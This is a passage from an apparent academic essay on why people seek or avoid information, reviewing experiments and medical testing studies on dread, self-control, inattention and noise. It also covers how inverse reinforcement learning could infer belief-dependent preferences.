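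These choices count against Kőszegi and Rabin's model and the suspense and surprise models, which all predict indifference at even odds. They also rule out simpler feelings about levels, such as those of Eliaz and Spiegler's two patients, who judge a test only by the variance of the posterior and so would not care which mentor they asked. Kreps and Porteus's model and Caplin and Leahy's can fit the majority, but only if the slope of φ or a is convex, as the slope of p³ is.

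Some people find full news worse than Paul's clue. In the first experiment, 30 percent turned down full news, but only 13 percent of a different group turned down Paul's clue. A function that is convex everywhere cannot explain this, because every step towards full news would then be an improvement. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that a function can explain the pattern if it is concave below the prior and convex above it, with losses weighing more than gains. Such a person accepts a little bad news for a chance of certain good news.

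The second experiment tested this trade-off within individuals, but only 54 of them preferred no news to full news. Of those, 56 percent chose a clue skewed toward good news over a less informative clue without that skew. This is close to an even split, so it shows that many information avoiders will accept some news, but not that most will.

### The thrill of gradual news

The three-box experiment provides the clearest evidence that the prior and the type of gradual news matter. Gul and colleagues ran it with 125 students in Maryland and offered them 1 to 50 cents to switch to the option they had not chosen. About a third refused even 50 cents, and 16 percent were indifferent in every problem.

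Among students with a strict preference, 61 percent chose gradual news when there was one prize, but 59 percent chose immediate news when there were two. When the experimenter opened all the boxes together, about 65 percent preferred this to happen at the start of the two minutes rather than the end, regardless of the number of prizes.

Five of the six theories require each person to choose the same way with one prize and with two. About 21 percent of the students broke this rule by strictly preferring gradual news with one prize and immediate news with two, while about 6 percent did the reverse. If switching were only noise, the two groups would be about the same size. So the five theories fail for a substantial minority, but the experiment does not refute them for everyone.

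The extra weight on peaks explains the minority's choices, since gradual news with one prize lets people get their hopes up even if they go on to lose. But the simplest version of that theory, in which v is linear, doesn't fit the choices between Paul and Nell. In that version, choosing gradual news with one prize requires a positive θ_h, and choosing immediate news with two prizes requires a positive θ_l. Their sum is then positive, which implies a preference for Nell, whereas most people chose Paul. A curved v can fit both patterns, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

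Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the number of prizes changes both the odds and the skew, so we can't tell from the experiment which one made people switch. An experimenter could separate the two effects by offering Paul's and Nell's kinds of clue at odds of 1/3 and again at 2/3.

Zimmermann's study used a longer wait. Participants won if three dice added up to more than a threshold. They could have all three thrown on the first day, one on each of three days, or all three on the third day. According to Gul and colleagues, 45 percent chose the first day, 31 percent chose one die a day and 24 percent chose the third day. An aversion to gradual news cannot explain why people chose one die a day. But the dice had not yet been thrown when people chose, whereas the contents of the boxes were already fixed.

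### When the draw itself is the news

In all six theories, it makes no difference whether the outcome is already settled. Suppose that after the first stage a person will have either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of a prize. The first stage could be a clue about a die already rolled under a cup, or a draw in which they win one of two lottery tickets with those odds. The possible beliefs and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so the theories predict the same choice.

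Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found that people preferred early news when the experiment described the uncertainty as something to learn about, but preferred delay when it described the same uncertainty as a lottery whose prizes were other lotteries. They paid to get news under the first description and to avoid it under the second. Nielsen found no aversion to gradual news under either description.

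Newer experiments only partly agree. Diecidue, Langer and colleagues (2026) ran three in *Timing and skewness of information revelation*. In the largest, people wanted early news whether the choice was described as being about learning or about lotteries. But they wanted a good-news skew only under the learning description, and preferred symmetric news under the lottery one. Another experiment ruled out the obvious explanation for differences in timing, that people treat an outcome differently once it is settled.

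*The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* reports an experiment in which people's choices also depended on what was uncertain. Most chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once, for both gains and losses. In many models, including Kreps and Porteus's, whether the value or the probability is uncertain shouldn't affect this choice. The paper suggests that people also care about the process of taking in information, which it calls "process utility".

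A learner can therefore reject indifference with some confidence, but should be more cautious about inferring what form a person's feelings take. Someone who declines a lottery ticket that comes with early news may still want early news from a doctor.

### Curiosity, boredom and planning

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that someone with standard preferences should want to hear about future income early, because it helps them decide how much to spend now. A fair test should therefore concern consumption rather than income. The Bonn shocks do, and participants could do nothing to avoid them. The other experiments used money, but participants waited only minutes in a laboratory with nothing to buy. The dice study is weaker here because people had days to plan.

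Even when the wait is short, someone may want to know about a shock to prepare for it mentally, which Ergin and Sarver would count as a hidden action. But a hidden use for the news can't explain why students gave up money to have their own box opened last.

Most people in Bonn chose to get their news all at once, although boredom should make gradual news more attractive because it gives people something to look forward to. The experimenter spoke to them every three minutes whichever option they picked, so choosing gradual news did not bring extra company. In Maryland, everyone waited two minutes and saw every box opened, and boredom would not explain preferring gradual news with one prize but not with two.

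Curiosity is harder to rule out. In five experiments with 2,361 people, *The demand for and avoidance of information* found that people wanted useless information more when it seemed important, when the question had come up recently and when they expected good news. Curiosity could easily explain why 76 percent wanted early news about the shocks. A curious person and one whose dread grows with the square root of the risk may both have a convex *a*, so their choices of when to learn can look the same.

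Curiosity could also explain the quiz result if the questions distracted people from the envelopes. Falk and Zimmermann therefore repeated the experiment with a chance of winning €2 instead of the shocks. The share who wanted early news was 69 percent with the quiz and 62 percent without it, so the quiz did not make people put off news in general. This supports an explanation based on dread, although €2 may not have aroused much curiosity.

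A better way to separate the two is to vary how good or bad the possible news is. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, did this with a lottery and a medical test. People were more willing to pay to learn the lottery result early when the prize was larger. They could also pay to avoid being tested for either of two types of herpes virus, and were about three times as likely to do so for the more feared type.

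Curiosity alone should make people keener to learn about important outcomes, whether good or bad. Savoring and dread explain why people were keener to learn lottery results when the prizes were larger, but less keen to learn test results for the more feared virus, provided that these feelings are not linear in probability. The medical evidence is harder to interpret than the lottery evidence because a person can act on a herpes result.

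## Does avoiding information show dread, self-control, inattention or noise?

Like a herpes result, much of the information that people refuse outside the laboratory is useful. Under the standard view, nobody should turn down free news that they can act on. There are four common explanations for why people do:

- Dread. Bad news hurts, and the hurt outweighs the use.
- Self-control. A present-biased person stays ignorant so that their later self will stick to a plan.
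- Inattention. Getting the news and making sense of it takes more effort than it seems worth.
- Noise. The person chooses erratically.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens if we change the situation:

| Explanation | The later action is fixed | The stakes rise | The message gets simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Still refuses | May refuse more | Still refuses |
| Self-control | Becomes indifferent | Depends on confidence | Still refuses |
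| Inattention | Still refuses, as the news has no use | Refuses less | Refuses less |
| Noise | Accepts half the time | Refuses less | No change |

Holding the later action fixed separates dread from self-control, but not from inattention. Ruling out inattention also requires news that takes no effort to receive, such as one word over the phone.

### Staying ignorant as self-discipline

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study a person deciding whether to consume something that may harm them later. The person can learn for free how harmful it is, but may stop before learning everything. For example, someone who fears that cigarettes are deadly may abstain, but would start smoking if they learned the harm was only moderate. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that, when this kind of ignorance arises, all the person's successive selves are better off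 than if they had learned everything.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001) applies the idea to effort. Suppose a patient with a bad knee could do exercises next month. The exercises take 30 units of effort and bring a later benefit of 100 if they work. A free scan today would show whether the chance of success is 25, 45 or 95 percent, all equally likely. The patient has a present bias of β = 0.6, meaning that anything later than the present gets 60 percent of its normal weight.

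Today, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so β reduces them equally. The patient therefore wants to do the exercises if the chance is above 30 percent. Next month, the effort will be immediate and β will reduce only the benefit, so the patient will do them only if the chance is above 50 percent.

Without the scan, the patient goes by the average chance of 55 percent and does the exercises, since 0.6 × 55 = 33 is more than 30. A patient who learns from the scan that the chance is 45 percent gives up, since 0.6 × 45 is only 27.

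| Plan | What the patient does next month | Value seen from today |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | Exercises in every case | 25 |
| Scan | Exercises only at 95 percent | 21.7 |
| Scan, with a commitment to exercise at 45 or 95 percent | Keeps the commitment | 26.7 |
| Scan, on a residential course that nobody can leave | Exercises in every case | 25 |

The patient refuses the scan but would want it if they could commit to acting sensibly on the result. If the exercises were compulsory, the patient would be indifferent to the scan. A patient who dreaded bad news about the knee could still refuse it in both cases.

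This patient would give up as much as 3.3 units next month to avoid the scan, so a willingness to give something up to stay ignorant doesn't prove dread. Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning to explain why people sometimes sabotage themselves. In experiments they cite, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test, which would make a bad score uninformative.

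The theory also predicts who should refuse a scan. Suppose the possible chances were 10, 30 and 95 percent. The average would be 45 percent, so without a scan the patient would not exercise. A scan could then only help, and its value would be 21.7. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that people with low confidence should seek feedback eagerly, and that among people confident enough to go ahead without it, the more confident have more to lose from learning the truth.

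People can also use ignorance as an excuse. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of people ignored free calorie information, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. It explains this behavior as a combination of present bias and a wish to avoid guilt. What people do after refusing information helps to distinguish this motive from self-discipline, since these diners overate while the knee patient who stays ignorant still does the exercises.

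### When news is too much trouble

A person may leave a test result unread because it is twelve pages long. This is reasonable if the result probably wouldn't change anything, but the person should make more effort when more depends on it.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean turned this into revealed-preference tests in 2015. Their tests need a record of how often a person takes each action in each state of the world, but the observer doesn't need to know how much effort attention takes. One test checks whether the person makes good use of what they know. If people who declined treatment after reading a letter would, on average, have done better by accepting treatment, their choices fail this test.

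Another test compares two decisions. Let π₁ and π₂ be the information that the person gathers for each, and let G₁(π) be the expected payoff in the first decision from using information π as well as possible, before subtracting the cost of attention. Define G₂(π) in the same way for the second. Then the choices must satisfy

G₁(π₁) + G₂(π₂) ≥ G₁(π₂) + G₂(π₁)

Swapping the person's attention between the two decisions must not raise the total payoff. This is because, after allowing for the costs of π₁ and π₂, the person preferred π₁ for the first decision and π₂ for the second. When we add these two comparisons, the costs cancel. With more than two decisions, no rearrangement of attention among them may raise the total.

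Suppose a right decision is worth 10 if it is about vitamins and 100 if it is about cancer. A patient reads letters about vitamins closely and gets the vitamin decision right 90 percent of the time, but barely glances at letters about cancer and gets the cancer decision right 60 percent of the time. The expected total for one decision of each kind is 9 + 60 = 69. Reading the cancer letters closely and glancing at the vitamin letters would raise it to 6 + 90 = 96, so the patient fails the test. If the letters are equally hard to read, the effort of reading cannot explain the choices, but stronger dread about cancer could.

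However, passing the test doesn't rule out dread. The costs cancel out no matter what they consist of, so a person whose dread depended only on how much they learned, not on the subject, would pass too.

The test also requires someone to vary the stakes. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers the related problem of how to tell from a radar's behaviour whether it is choosing its observations optimally. He contrasts classical inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer only watches the system, with revealed-preference methods, in which the observer probes the system and records its responses.

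### What noise alone predicts

When useless news is equally easy to get now or later, people whose choices reflect only Boltzmann noise will split evenly between the two dates, whatever σ is. An uneven split therefore shows a preference for one date, and the more uneven the split, the stronger the preference.

If 80 percent choose "later", the formula gives the gap in value directly:

σ × ln(0.80/0.20) = σ × ln 4 ≈ 1.39σ

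If 80 percent of people choose to hear the news later, "later" is worth 1.39 noise units more than "now". In the Bonn experiment with electric shocks, 76 percent wanted the useless news early, which implies that "now" was worth 1.15 units more than "later". A learner can convert these gaps into money by adding a payment to one option. If offering $5 to hear the news now reduced the share choosing "later" from 80 to 50 percent, "later" would be worth $5 more than "now", and one noise unit, σ, would be about $3.60.

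The learner needs enough people to tell whether an uneven split is just luck. If 100 people chose at random, 60 or more would pick "later" about 3 percent of the time. An even split can also hide strong tastes, if half the group hates waiting and the other half hates knowing. Asking everyone twice would reveal this, because a quarter of people would say "later" both times if they were choosing at random, but nearly half would if the group had strong, opposite tastes.

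If noise is the only reason people refuse useful news, most people will still accept it, because accepting has the higher value. Noise alone could therefore explain a refusal rate below half.

### Refused tests for cancer risk

Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study by Caryn Lerman and colleagues in which 46 percent of people who had their blood tested for genetic mutations refused results that would have shown whether they were susceptible to breast cancer. Their blood had already been tested, so the trouble of being tested is a poor explanation for refusing. Inattention also seems unlikely when the stakes are so high, unless the results were hard to understand.

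Noise is harder to exclude, because 46 percent is less than half. But noise would explain that figure only if the result were worth just 0.16 noise units to people, which seems too little for news about cancer. Dread would explain such a low value, but so could self-control, for example if a woman feared that a reassuring result would make her skip screening. Researchers could have ruled out self-control by offering the results to women whose later screening was already fixed.

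Other studies found different refusal rates. In another study by Lerman, reported by CancerNetwork, 90 of 282 people declined a test for mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. In *Community-Based Hereditary Breast and Ovarian Cancer Family History Assessment and Genetic Testing*, 37 of 111 high-risk women in California declined free testing, and another 23 neither declined nor completed a test. Staff could not reach 18 of those 23, and 4 had trouble activating their test kits, so it would be wrong to count all 23 as refusals.

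People seem more likely to decline a test when its result is less useful. *Increased access to TP53 analysis through breast cancer multi-gene panels* found that 11 of 47 people declined a test of the TP53 gene, compared with 13 of 776 who declined tests of BRCA1 and BRCA2. It suggests that people declined the TP53 test because doctors have no effective prevention for all the cancers it predicts. In noise units, the net value of testing falls from 4.1 for BRCA1 and BRCA2 to 1.2 for TP53. Dread could produce this difference, because a less useful test does less to outweigh the fear. Inattention or noise could also produce it, because people have less reason to bother with a less useful test.

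### Huntington's disease

The most detailed evidence concerns Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of carrying the mutation, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. The genetic test is conclusive. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had been tested when they joined the study.

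Over ten years about 7 percent took the test, and only about 5 percent did so before showing symptoms. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300. Oster and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for not testing. Sixty percent said a preference for living with uncertainty was important, while 20 percent said this about the financial cost and 8 percent about the time.

The refusers' beliefs also did not match their symptoms. Examiners were more than 99 percent confident that some untested people were ill. On average, these people put their own chance of carrying the mutation at 52 percent, and 11 percent of them put it at zero. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not. But untested people generally retired at the same rate as known non-carriers, even when their symptoms implied a risk of 90 percent or more.

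Oster and colleagues explain these facts with a model in which untested people choose what to believe. An optimistic belief feels good while they wait, but they must act on it, so it leads to mistakes. Let the value of being healthy and acting accordingly be 1, and let the value of being ill and acting accordingly be 0. A person who is ill but acts healthy loses a further Ω. Let κ be the weight on anticipation over the wait. For a person with risk p who would otherwise live as if healthy, the test is worth

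p(Ω − κ)

before subtracting its price. The test saves them from a mistake costing Ω, but if they are ill it also takes away a pleasant belief worth κ. With p = 0.5, Ω = 0.4 and κ = 0.3, the test is worth 0.05, so even a small cost would put the person off. If κ were zero, it would be worth 0.20. If κ were above 0.4, the person would refuse even a free test. When κ is below Ω, the value rises with p over this range, which fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse.

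Oster and colleagues compare this model with four rivals:

| Model | Rare testing | Optimistic beliefs | Acting healthy at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wishful thinking | Only with higher testing costs | Yes | Yes |
| Dread with accurate beliefs | Yes | No | Only with lopsided losses |
| No anticipation | Only with high testing costs | No | Only with lopsided losses |
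| Procrastination from present bias | Yes | No | No |

"Lopsided losses" means that a healthy person who acts ill loses far more than an ill person who acts healthy. This could explain why people at 90 percent risk live as if they were healthy only if the first loss were at least nine times the second. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and have children too early or too late. If people thought one mistake was much worse, most should have avoided it, but 50 percent preferred to retire too early and 57 percent preferred to have children too early. This is weak evidence against lopsided losses, since the survey did not ask how much worse one mistake was than the other, and the respondents were not at risk of Huntington's.

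A stronger argument that fees and effort don't explain avoidance comes from people who took the test after they already knew the answer. In another data set, 75 percent of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take the test as confirmation. The test required the same fees and effort, but they learned little from it. They may have needed proof for a disability claim, and Oster and colleagues have to assume some benefit of this kind. But if fees or effort had kept people away before, proof would have to benefit them more than planning the rest of their lives correctly, which seems unlikely.

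Noise can't explain the avoidance, because far more than half refused useful news. Inattention is implausible too, since the test result is a simple yes or no and the researchers repeatedly asked participants about their risk. The participants' optimistic beliefs count against an account of dread in which people update by Bayes' rule, as Eliaz and Spiegler's two patients do, but fit one in which people manage dread by believing something more comfortable. Wishful thinking remains a close alternative, and Oster and colleagues acknowledge that little in their data distinguishes it from their own model.

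They do not consider that people might stay ignorant as a form of self-discipline, because the present bias in their comparison is ordinary procrastination. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, news does harm only if a person learns from it that an effort is still worthwhile but no longer tempting enough to make, like the exercises with a 45 percent chance of success. For example, someone who learned that they had the mutation might stop saving for their own care. Fear of this could lead people to refuse the test, but it would not lead those with unmistakable symptoms to put their risk at 52 percent.

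### HIV results and small payments

In rural Malawi, a small payment was often enough to get people to collect their HIV test results. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) reports an experiment in which nurses tested 2,812 people at home. Two to four months later, people could collect their results from a tent an average of two kilometres away. Each person had drawn a token worth between zero and three dollars if they went.

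Without a payment, 34 percent collected their results. The smallest payment, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, doubled that share. It raised the net value of collecting results from −0.66 to +0.75, measured in noise units. If everyone were equally reluctant and valued money equally, roughly half of that payment would have offset the reluctance.

So most people's reasons for staying away were weak. Mild dread, the effort of the walk or a habit of putting things off could each explain their absence, and so could noise combined with the effort of the walk. Strong dread doesn't fit, unless the payment also gave people an excuse to be seen at the tent. But Oster and colleagues note that about 20 percent of those offered money still did not come. Strong dread is a more likely explanation for them, although some may have been busy or away. The figures also leave out the 9 percent who had refused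 the original test, who may have been the most afraid.

### Appointments and lost deposits

A later experiment in Malawi tested self-control more directly. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) found in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* that ordinary appointments more than doubled HIV testing among men at high risk. They recruited 1,232 men in bars in the city of Zomba, where clinics offered free tests without an appointment and usually without a wait. All the men also got a small voucher for visiting a clinic.

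The experimenters offered some men an appointment at a time of their choice, with a reminder call two days before. They offered others the chance to deposit $1.38 of their survey payment, about half a day's income, and get it back only if they visited a clinic. Some men got both offers and some got neither.

| Offer | Effect on testing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11 percent took a test |
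| Deposit | +8 |
| Appointment | +16 |
| Both | +18 |

Before revealing who would get which offer, Derksen and colleagues asked all the men whether they wanted the deposit scheme, and 51 percent said yes. This suggests that many of them wanted to know their HIV status but doubted that they would go for a test. Appointments raised testing by nearly 20 percentage points among the men who had wanted the deposit, more than twice the effect among those who had not.

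Present bias therefore explains much of this behaviour, but in the form of procrastination. A man who stayed ignorant to discipline his later self would have no reason to pay for help to learn his status. Strong dread is also unlikely to explain most of the men's behaviour, since 87 percent said they would take a test on the spot. Forgetting probably contributed, because the appointments came with reminders. But 67 percent of the men who got a reminder and took a test did so on the day of the appointment, which a reminder alone would not explain.

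Many men overestimated how much the deposit would help them. Of the men who signed up for the deposit without being offered an appointment, 64 percent never visited a clinic and lost their money. A learner that took the deposit as proof that a man would visit a clinic would be wrong about most of these men.

Dread may explain why some men came to the clinics but left without a test. Men got the deposit back for visiting, whether or not they took the test. About 5 percent of the men who got neither offer came for their voucher and left without a test, compared with 9 percent of those offered the deposit. Derksen and colleagues attribute this to fear of the result. These men had already made the trip and the test was free, so neither the journey nor forgetfulness can explain why they left. But some may have come only for the money.

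### Investors who do not look

Salonia cites studies by Karlsson and colleagues (2009) and Sicherman and colleagues (2016) as evidence that investors avoid information when they expect the market to be doing badly. Pure noise cannot explain avoidance that varies with the market. Inattention can explain it only if looking is less useful, or more work, when prices fall.

Dread and self-control both remain possible explanations. Someone saving for retirement might avoid checking their account because seeing a loss is painful, or because they would panic and sell. One way to tell would be to study accounts that people cannot sell or withdraw from for several years. If their owners also look less often after a fall in value, they are not doing it to avoid a bad trade.

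### Present bias or distorted beliefs?

If investors do want to restrict their own later choices, the learner still has to work out why. They may be present-biased, or, as in Salonia's model, they may expect to distort the news and then act on the distortion. Offering news together with a commitment therefore separates both explanations from simple dread, but not from each other.

The knee patient shows how to tell them apart. Suppose the scan puts the chance of success at 45 percent, and the patient doesn't want to do the exercises. A present-biased patient accepts the figure but finds the effort too great today. A patient with distorted beliefs prefers to think that the knee will heal by itself. Three changes would help to separate them:

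- Delay the action. After the scan, ask the patient to make a binding choice about exercises that start a month later. The effort and the benefit are now both in the future, so the present-biased patient compares 0.6 × 30 = 18 with 0.6 × 45 = 27 and signs up. The other patient still sees no need.
- Offer a separate commitment for each possible result. In Salonia's model, people need no commitment after the news they most wanted to hear. A patient with a strong present bias can need one even then. With β = 0.3, a 95 percent chance of success is worth only 28.5 when the time comes, which is less than the effort.
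- Pay for accurate forecasts. After the scan, offer the patient a reward for correctly stating how likely the knee is to recover with and without the exercises. Present bias gives no reason to misstate the odds, whereas a patient who believes the comforting version will get them wrong.

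## What a preference learner would have to model and ask

A preference learner can use tests like these only if its model specifies the form that feelings about beliefs take, and if the choices it learns from vary the factors that separate those feelings from impatience, time inconsistency and noise.

### Putting beliefs into the model

Engineers already plan for agents that cannot see the full state of the world, such as a robot with a noisy camera, by treating the agent's belief as the state. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, studies a version in which the reward can be any function of the belief. Researchers use it for sensors that have to reduce uncertainty, and for privacy, where the aim is to increase it. A preference learner could apply the same model to a patient in five steps:

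1. Make the belief part of the state, alongside the dates of any appointments. Let b(x) be the patient's probability for world state x. After action a and message y, the new belief is b′(x) = P(y | x, a) Σ_z P(x | z, a) b(z) / P(y | b, a), where z runs over the previous states. Phoning for the test result moves a 1 percent risk to 16.1 or 0.05 percent, and not phoning leaves it at 1 percent.
2. Let the reward depend on the belief: R(b, a) = Σ_x b(x) r(x, a) + f(b). The sum is the ordinary reward, averaged over what the patient thinks may be true, and f is anticipatory utility.
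3. Work out the value of each action: Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + δ Σ_y P(y | b, a) V(b′), where V is the value of being able to choose again with belief b′.
4. Turn the values into choice probabilities with Boltzmann noise.
5. Invert the model by searching for the f, δ and σ that make the observed choices most likely.

If people have feelings about changes in their beliefs, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, the reward must depend on both the old belief and the new one. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) uses rewards of this form, R(b, a, b′).

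Suppose a patient with a 1 percent risk can hear the result today or in four weeks, with δ = 1 and σ = 2. If weekly dread is 10√p, hearing today is 2.2 units better over the four weeks than waiting, and the model predicts that 75 percent of such patients will phone today. If weekly dread is 100p², hearing today is 0.57 units worse, and the model predicts 43 percent. Without f, it predicts 50 percent. A single percentage cannot determine the shape of the dread, its strength and the noise, since halving both the dread and σ leaves the prediction unchanged. The learner also needs choices at several levels of risk, and a payment to set the scale.

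Computing V exactly is usually intractable. Approximations have guarantees if a small change in belief can change V only by a limited amount. Over an unlimited horizon, earlier work proved that V meets this condition only for discount factors below 0.5, which would exclude almost any patient deciding week by week. Molloy proves it for every discount factor below 1, provided that the reward meets the same condition. Dread of 100p² meets it, but dread of 10√p does not because it is infinitely steep at zero risk, though a series of straight lines can approximate it. Other methods require the reward to be convex in beliefs, which would rule out patients who prefer not to know.

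### What existing methods recover

Several IRL methods deal with agents whose beliefs the learner cannot see. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two by Choi and Kim, one for a learner that knows the agent's policy and one for a learner that has only records of behaviour. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) points out that such methods need a lot of data because the agent and the learner have different information. Most also have to solve an intractable planning problem for each reward they try. Djeumou and colleagues ease both problems by giving the learner part of the task description in advance, which for our patient might be the rule that the procedure must happen within the month.

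Inverse rational control infers an agent's rewards together with its beliefs about how the world works. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the idea to foraging animals, and Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended it to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020). They first trained neural networks to act well under every combination of rewards and beliefs in a chosen family, then looked for the combination that made the recorded actions most likely, averaging over what the agent might have seen. The method recovered the actual rewards and beliefs of simulated agents in the "catching fireflies" neuroscience task.

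In this method, the reward for a belief is the average reward of the states it covers, so there is no f. The method also assumes that people act rationally given what they believe. If a patient hurried to get a painful injection, the method might infer that the patient expected the pain to get worse.

Krishnamurthy describes a method that comes closer to what a learner would need to model dread. An analyst applies Caplin and Dean's tests to choices from at least two environments with different payoffs, and works out which payoffs and costs of information could explain those choices. The cost is the average of a function of the prior and the posterior, so it has the same mathematical form as anticipatory utility. As with the tests, the analyst could not tell whether a high cost reflected effort or dread.

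Standard IRL leaves out people's attitudes to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) infers them separately from rewards. It considers someone choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Most people would gamble more readily if they already had €1,000, so the model adds the total reward so far to the state, much as a model of dread adds beliefs. The learner has to know the rewards in advance. Even then, many attitudes to risk fit the behaviour in one environment, and observing several environments narrows them down.

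*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to infer what drivers tend to overlook. The study simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 short trips by each. The method estimated the tendency to ignore cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times the penalty for hitting a cone, so the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias. Dread may likewise be easiest to detect when little else depends on the choice, as when people decide whether to hear news they can't act on.

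None of these studies tested its method on savoring or dread.

Putting beliefs in the state also requires knowing what the person believes. Rawat and Rust note that researchers usually assume people know the true odds, which is a strong assumption. If researchers already know the reward, they can infer the beliefs. One study did this with professional tennis players, who want to win the game. It used where they serve to infer how they think each serve affects their chances. When a learner is studying dread, both the beliefs and the reward are unknown.

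Even correct beliefs about familiar situations may not determine what someone will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that knows exactly how two treatments work in its usual patients, then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two internal models fit everything an observer has seen. Under one, the treatments now have expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and under the other 0.8 and 0.4, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose. A learner studying patients can avoid some of this difficulty by telling them the odds and checking that they understand.

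### Why a second environment helps

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that choices in two environments can determine a reward up to an added constant, provided the reward is the same in both and the transition rules or discount factors differ enough. In a single environment, the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the learner sees only the combination. A second environment helps separate the two because it combines the same immediate reward with a different future.

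The clinic that could not distinguish a valuable procedure from a painful wait provides an example. Let G be the reward for having the procedure and W the reward for a week of waiting, and suppose patients either go today or book for next week. With δ = 0.9, going today is better by

G − (W + 0.9G) = 0.1G − W

This equals 1 under both earlier rewards (G = 10 and W = 0, or G = 0 and W = −1). With σ = 2, 62 percent of patients go today in either case.

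Suppose a second clinic treats a form of the condition that clears up by itself in half of patients within a week. Going today is then better by 0.55G − W, so 94 percent of patients go today if the procedure is valuable, but still only 62 percent if the wait is painful. The difference between the two clinics' gaps is 0.45G, so the learner can solve for G and then W.

If only 1 percent of cases cleared up on their own, the two predictions for the second clinic would be 63 and 62 percent, and telling them apart reliably would take more than 10,000 patients. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating choice probabilities can matter a great deal when the two environments are nearly alike. Skalse and Abate note that this theorem, like the other identification results they review, assumes exponential discounting. Earlier IRL methods for hyperbolic discounters had no identification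 results.

### What has to vary

The obvious way to create a second environment for dread is to offer different medical tests. But as in Eliaz and Spiegler's model, this cannot reveal the linear part of anticipation. Such environments do not meet Cao and colleagues' definition of "sufficiently different". Let w and w̃ be functions of the state, and write E and Ẽ for expectations over the next state in the two environments. The environments differ enough if the equation

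w(s) − δE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − δ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant.

Let the state be the patient's belief b, and let w and w̃ both be the linear function c·b. If the environments differ only in their tests, then by Bayes' rule the expected next belief is b in both. Both sides then equal (1 − δ)c·b whatever the patient does. The equation therefore holds even though neither function is constant, so the environments do not differ enough.

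Comparing people with different discount factors doesn't help either, because multiplying w̃ by (1 − δ)/(1 − δ̃) makes the two sides equal again. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which a reward can be identified from two people who share it but have different discount factors. Tests alone cannot meet those conditions when dread is linear. It would also be hard to find two patients who differed in patience but had identical feelings.

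Patients' choices can reveal the linear part of dread only if their actions can change the odds or the dates. Odds that change by themselves are not enough, because if an illness has the same chance of clearing up whatever the patient does, linear dread still cancels out of every choice.

The learner can separate linear dread from ordinary concern about the illness by changing the dates, once it has allowed for discounting. Changing the odds reveals only the sum of the two.

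Information choices and dated outcomes therefore reveal different parts of f. Suppose a patient may need a painful procedure, and let f(p) be the patient's weekly feeling when the probability of the procedure is p, with f(0) = 0.

- Choices between dates for a certain procedure show that each week of waiting costs 0.86. So f(1) = −0.86.
- At even odds, finding out now whether the procedure is necessary is worth 0.10 a week. Someone who finds out has an average feeling of −0.43, so f(½) must be −0.53.

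Tests at other odds would fill in the rest of the curve. If the learner has the wrong discount factor, f(1) will be wrong and the whole curve will tilt. The method also assumes that the patient feels the same about a procedure that is sure to happen whether they have always known about it or have just learned of it.

### Asking instead of watching

*From Observation to Intervention* shows that a learner that only watches, waiting for suitable variation to occur naturally, can fail completely. For example, suppose a treatment works half the time, and its user notices every success but mistakes 40 percent of the failures for successes. The treatment seems to this user to work 70 percent of the time, so the user makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased person whose treatment really does work 70 percent of the time. An observer that sees only those choices can do no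 better than guess which of the two it is watching.

The paper's remedy is to make the chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, but someone with confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because they overlook failures more readily the more confident they are. This intervention does not work for every bias that stays the same whatever the person believes, and the paper leaves open whether watching without intervening could reveal confirmation bias.

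No clinic should arrange for its patients' treatments to fail, but it can safely vary dates, prices and commitments. These five questions do so:

1. Pain: an injection will hurt as much and work as well whenever the patient has it. Today or in four weeks?
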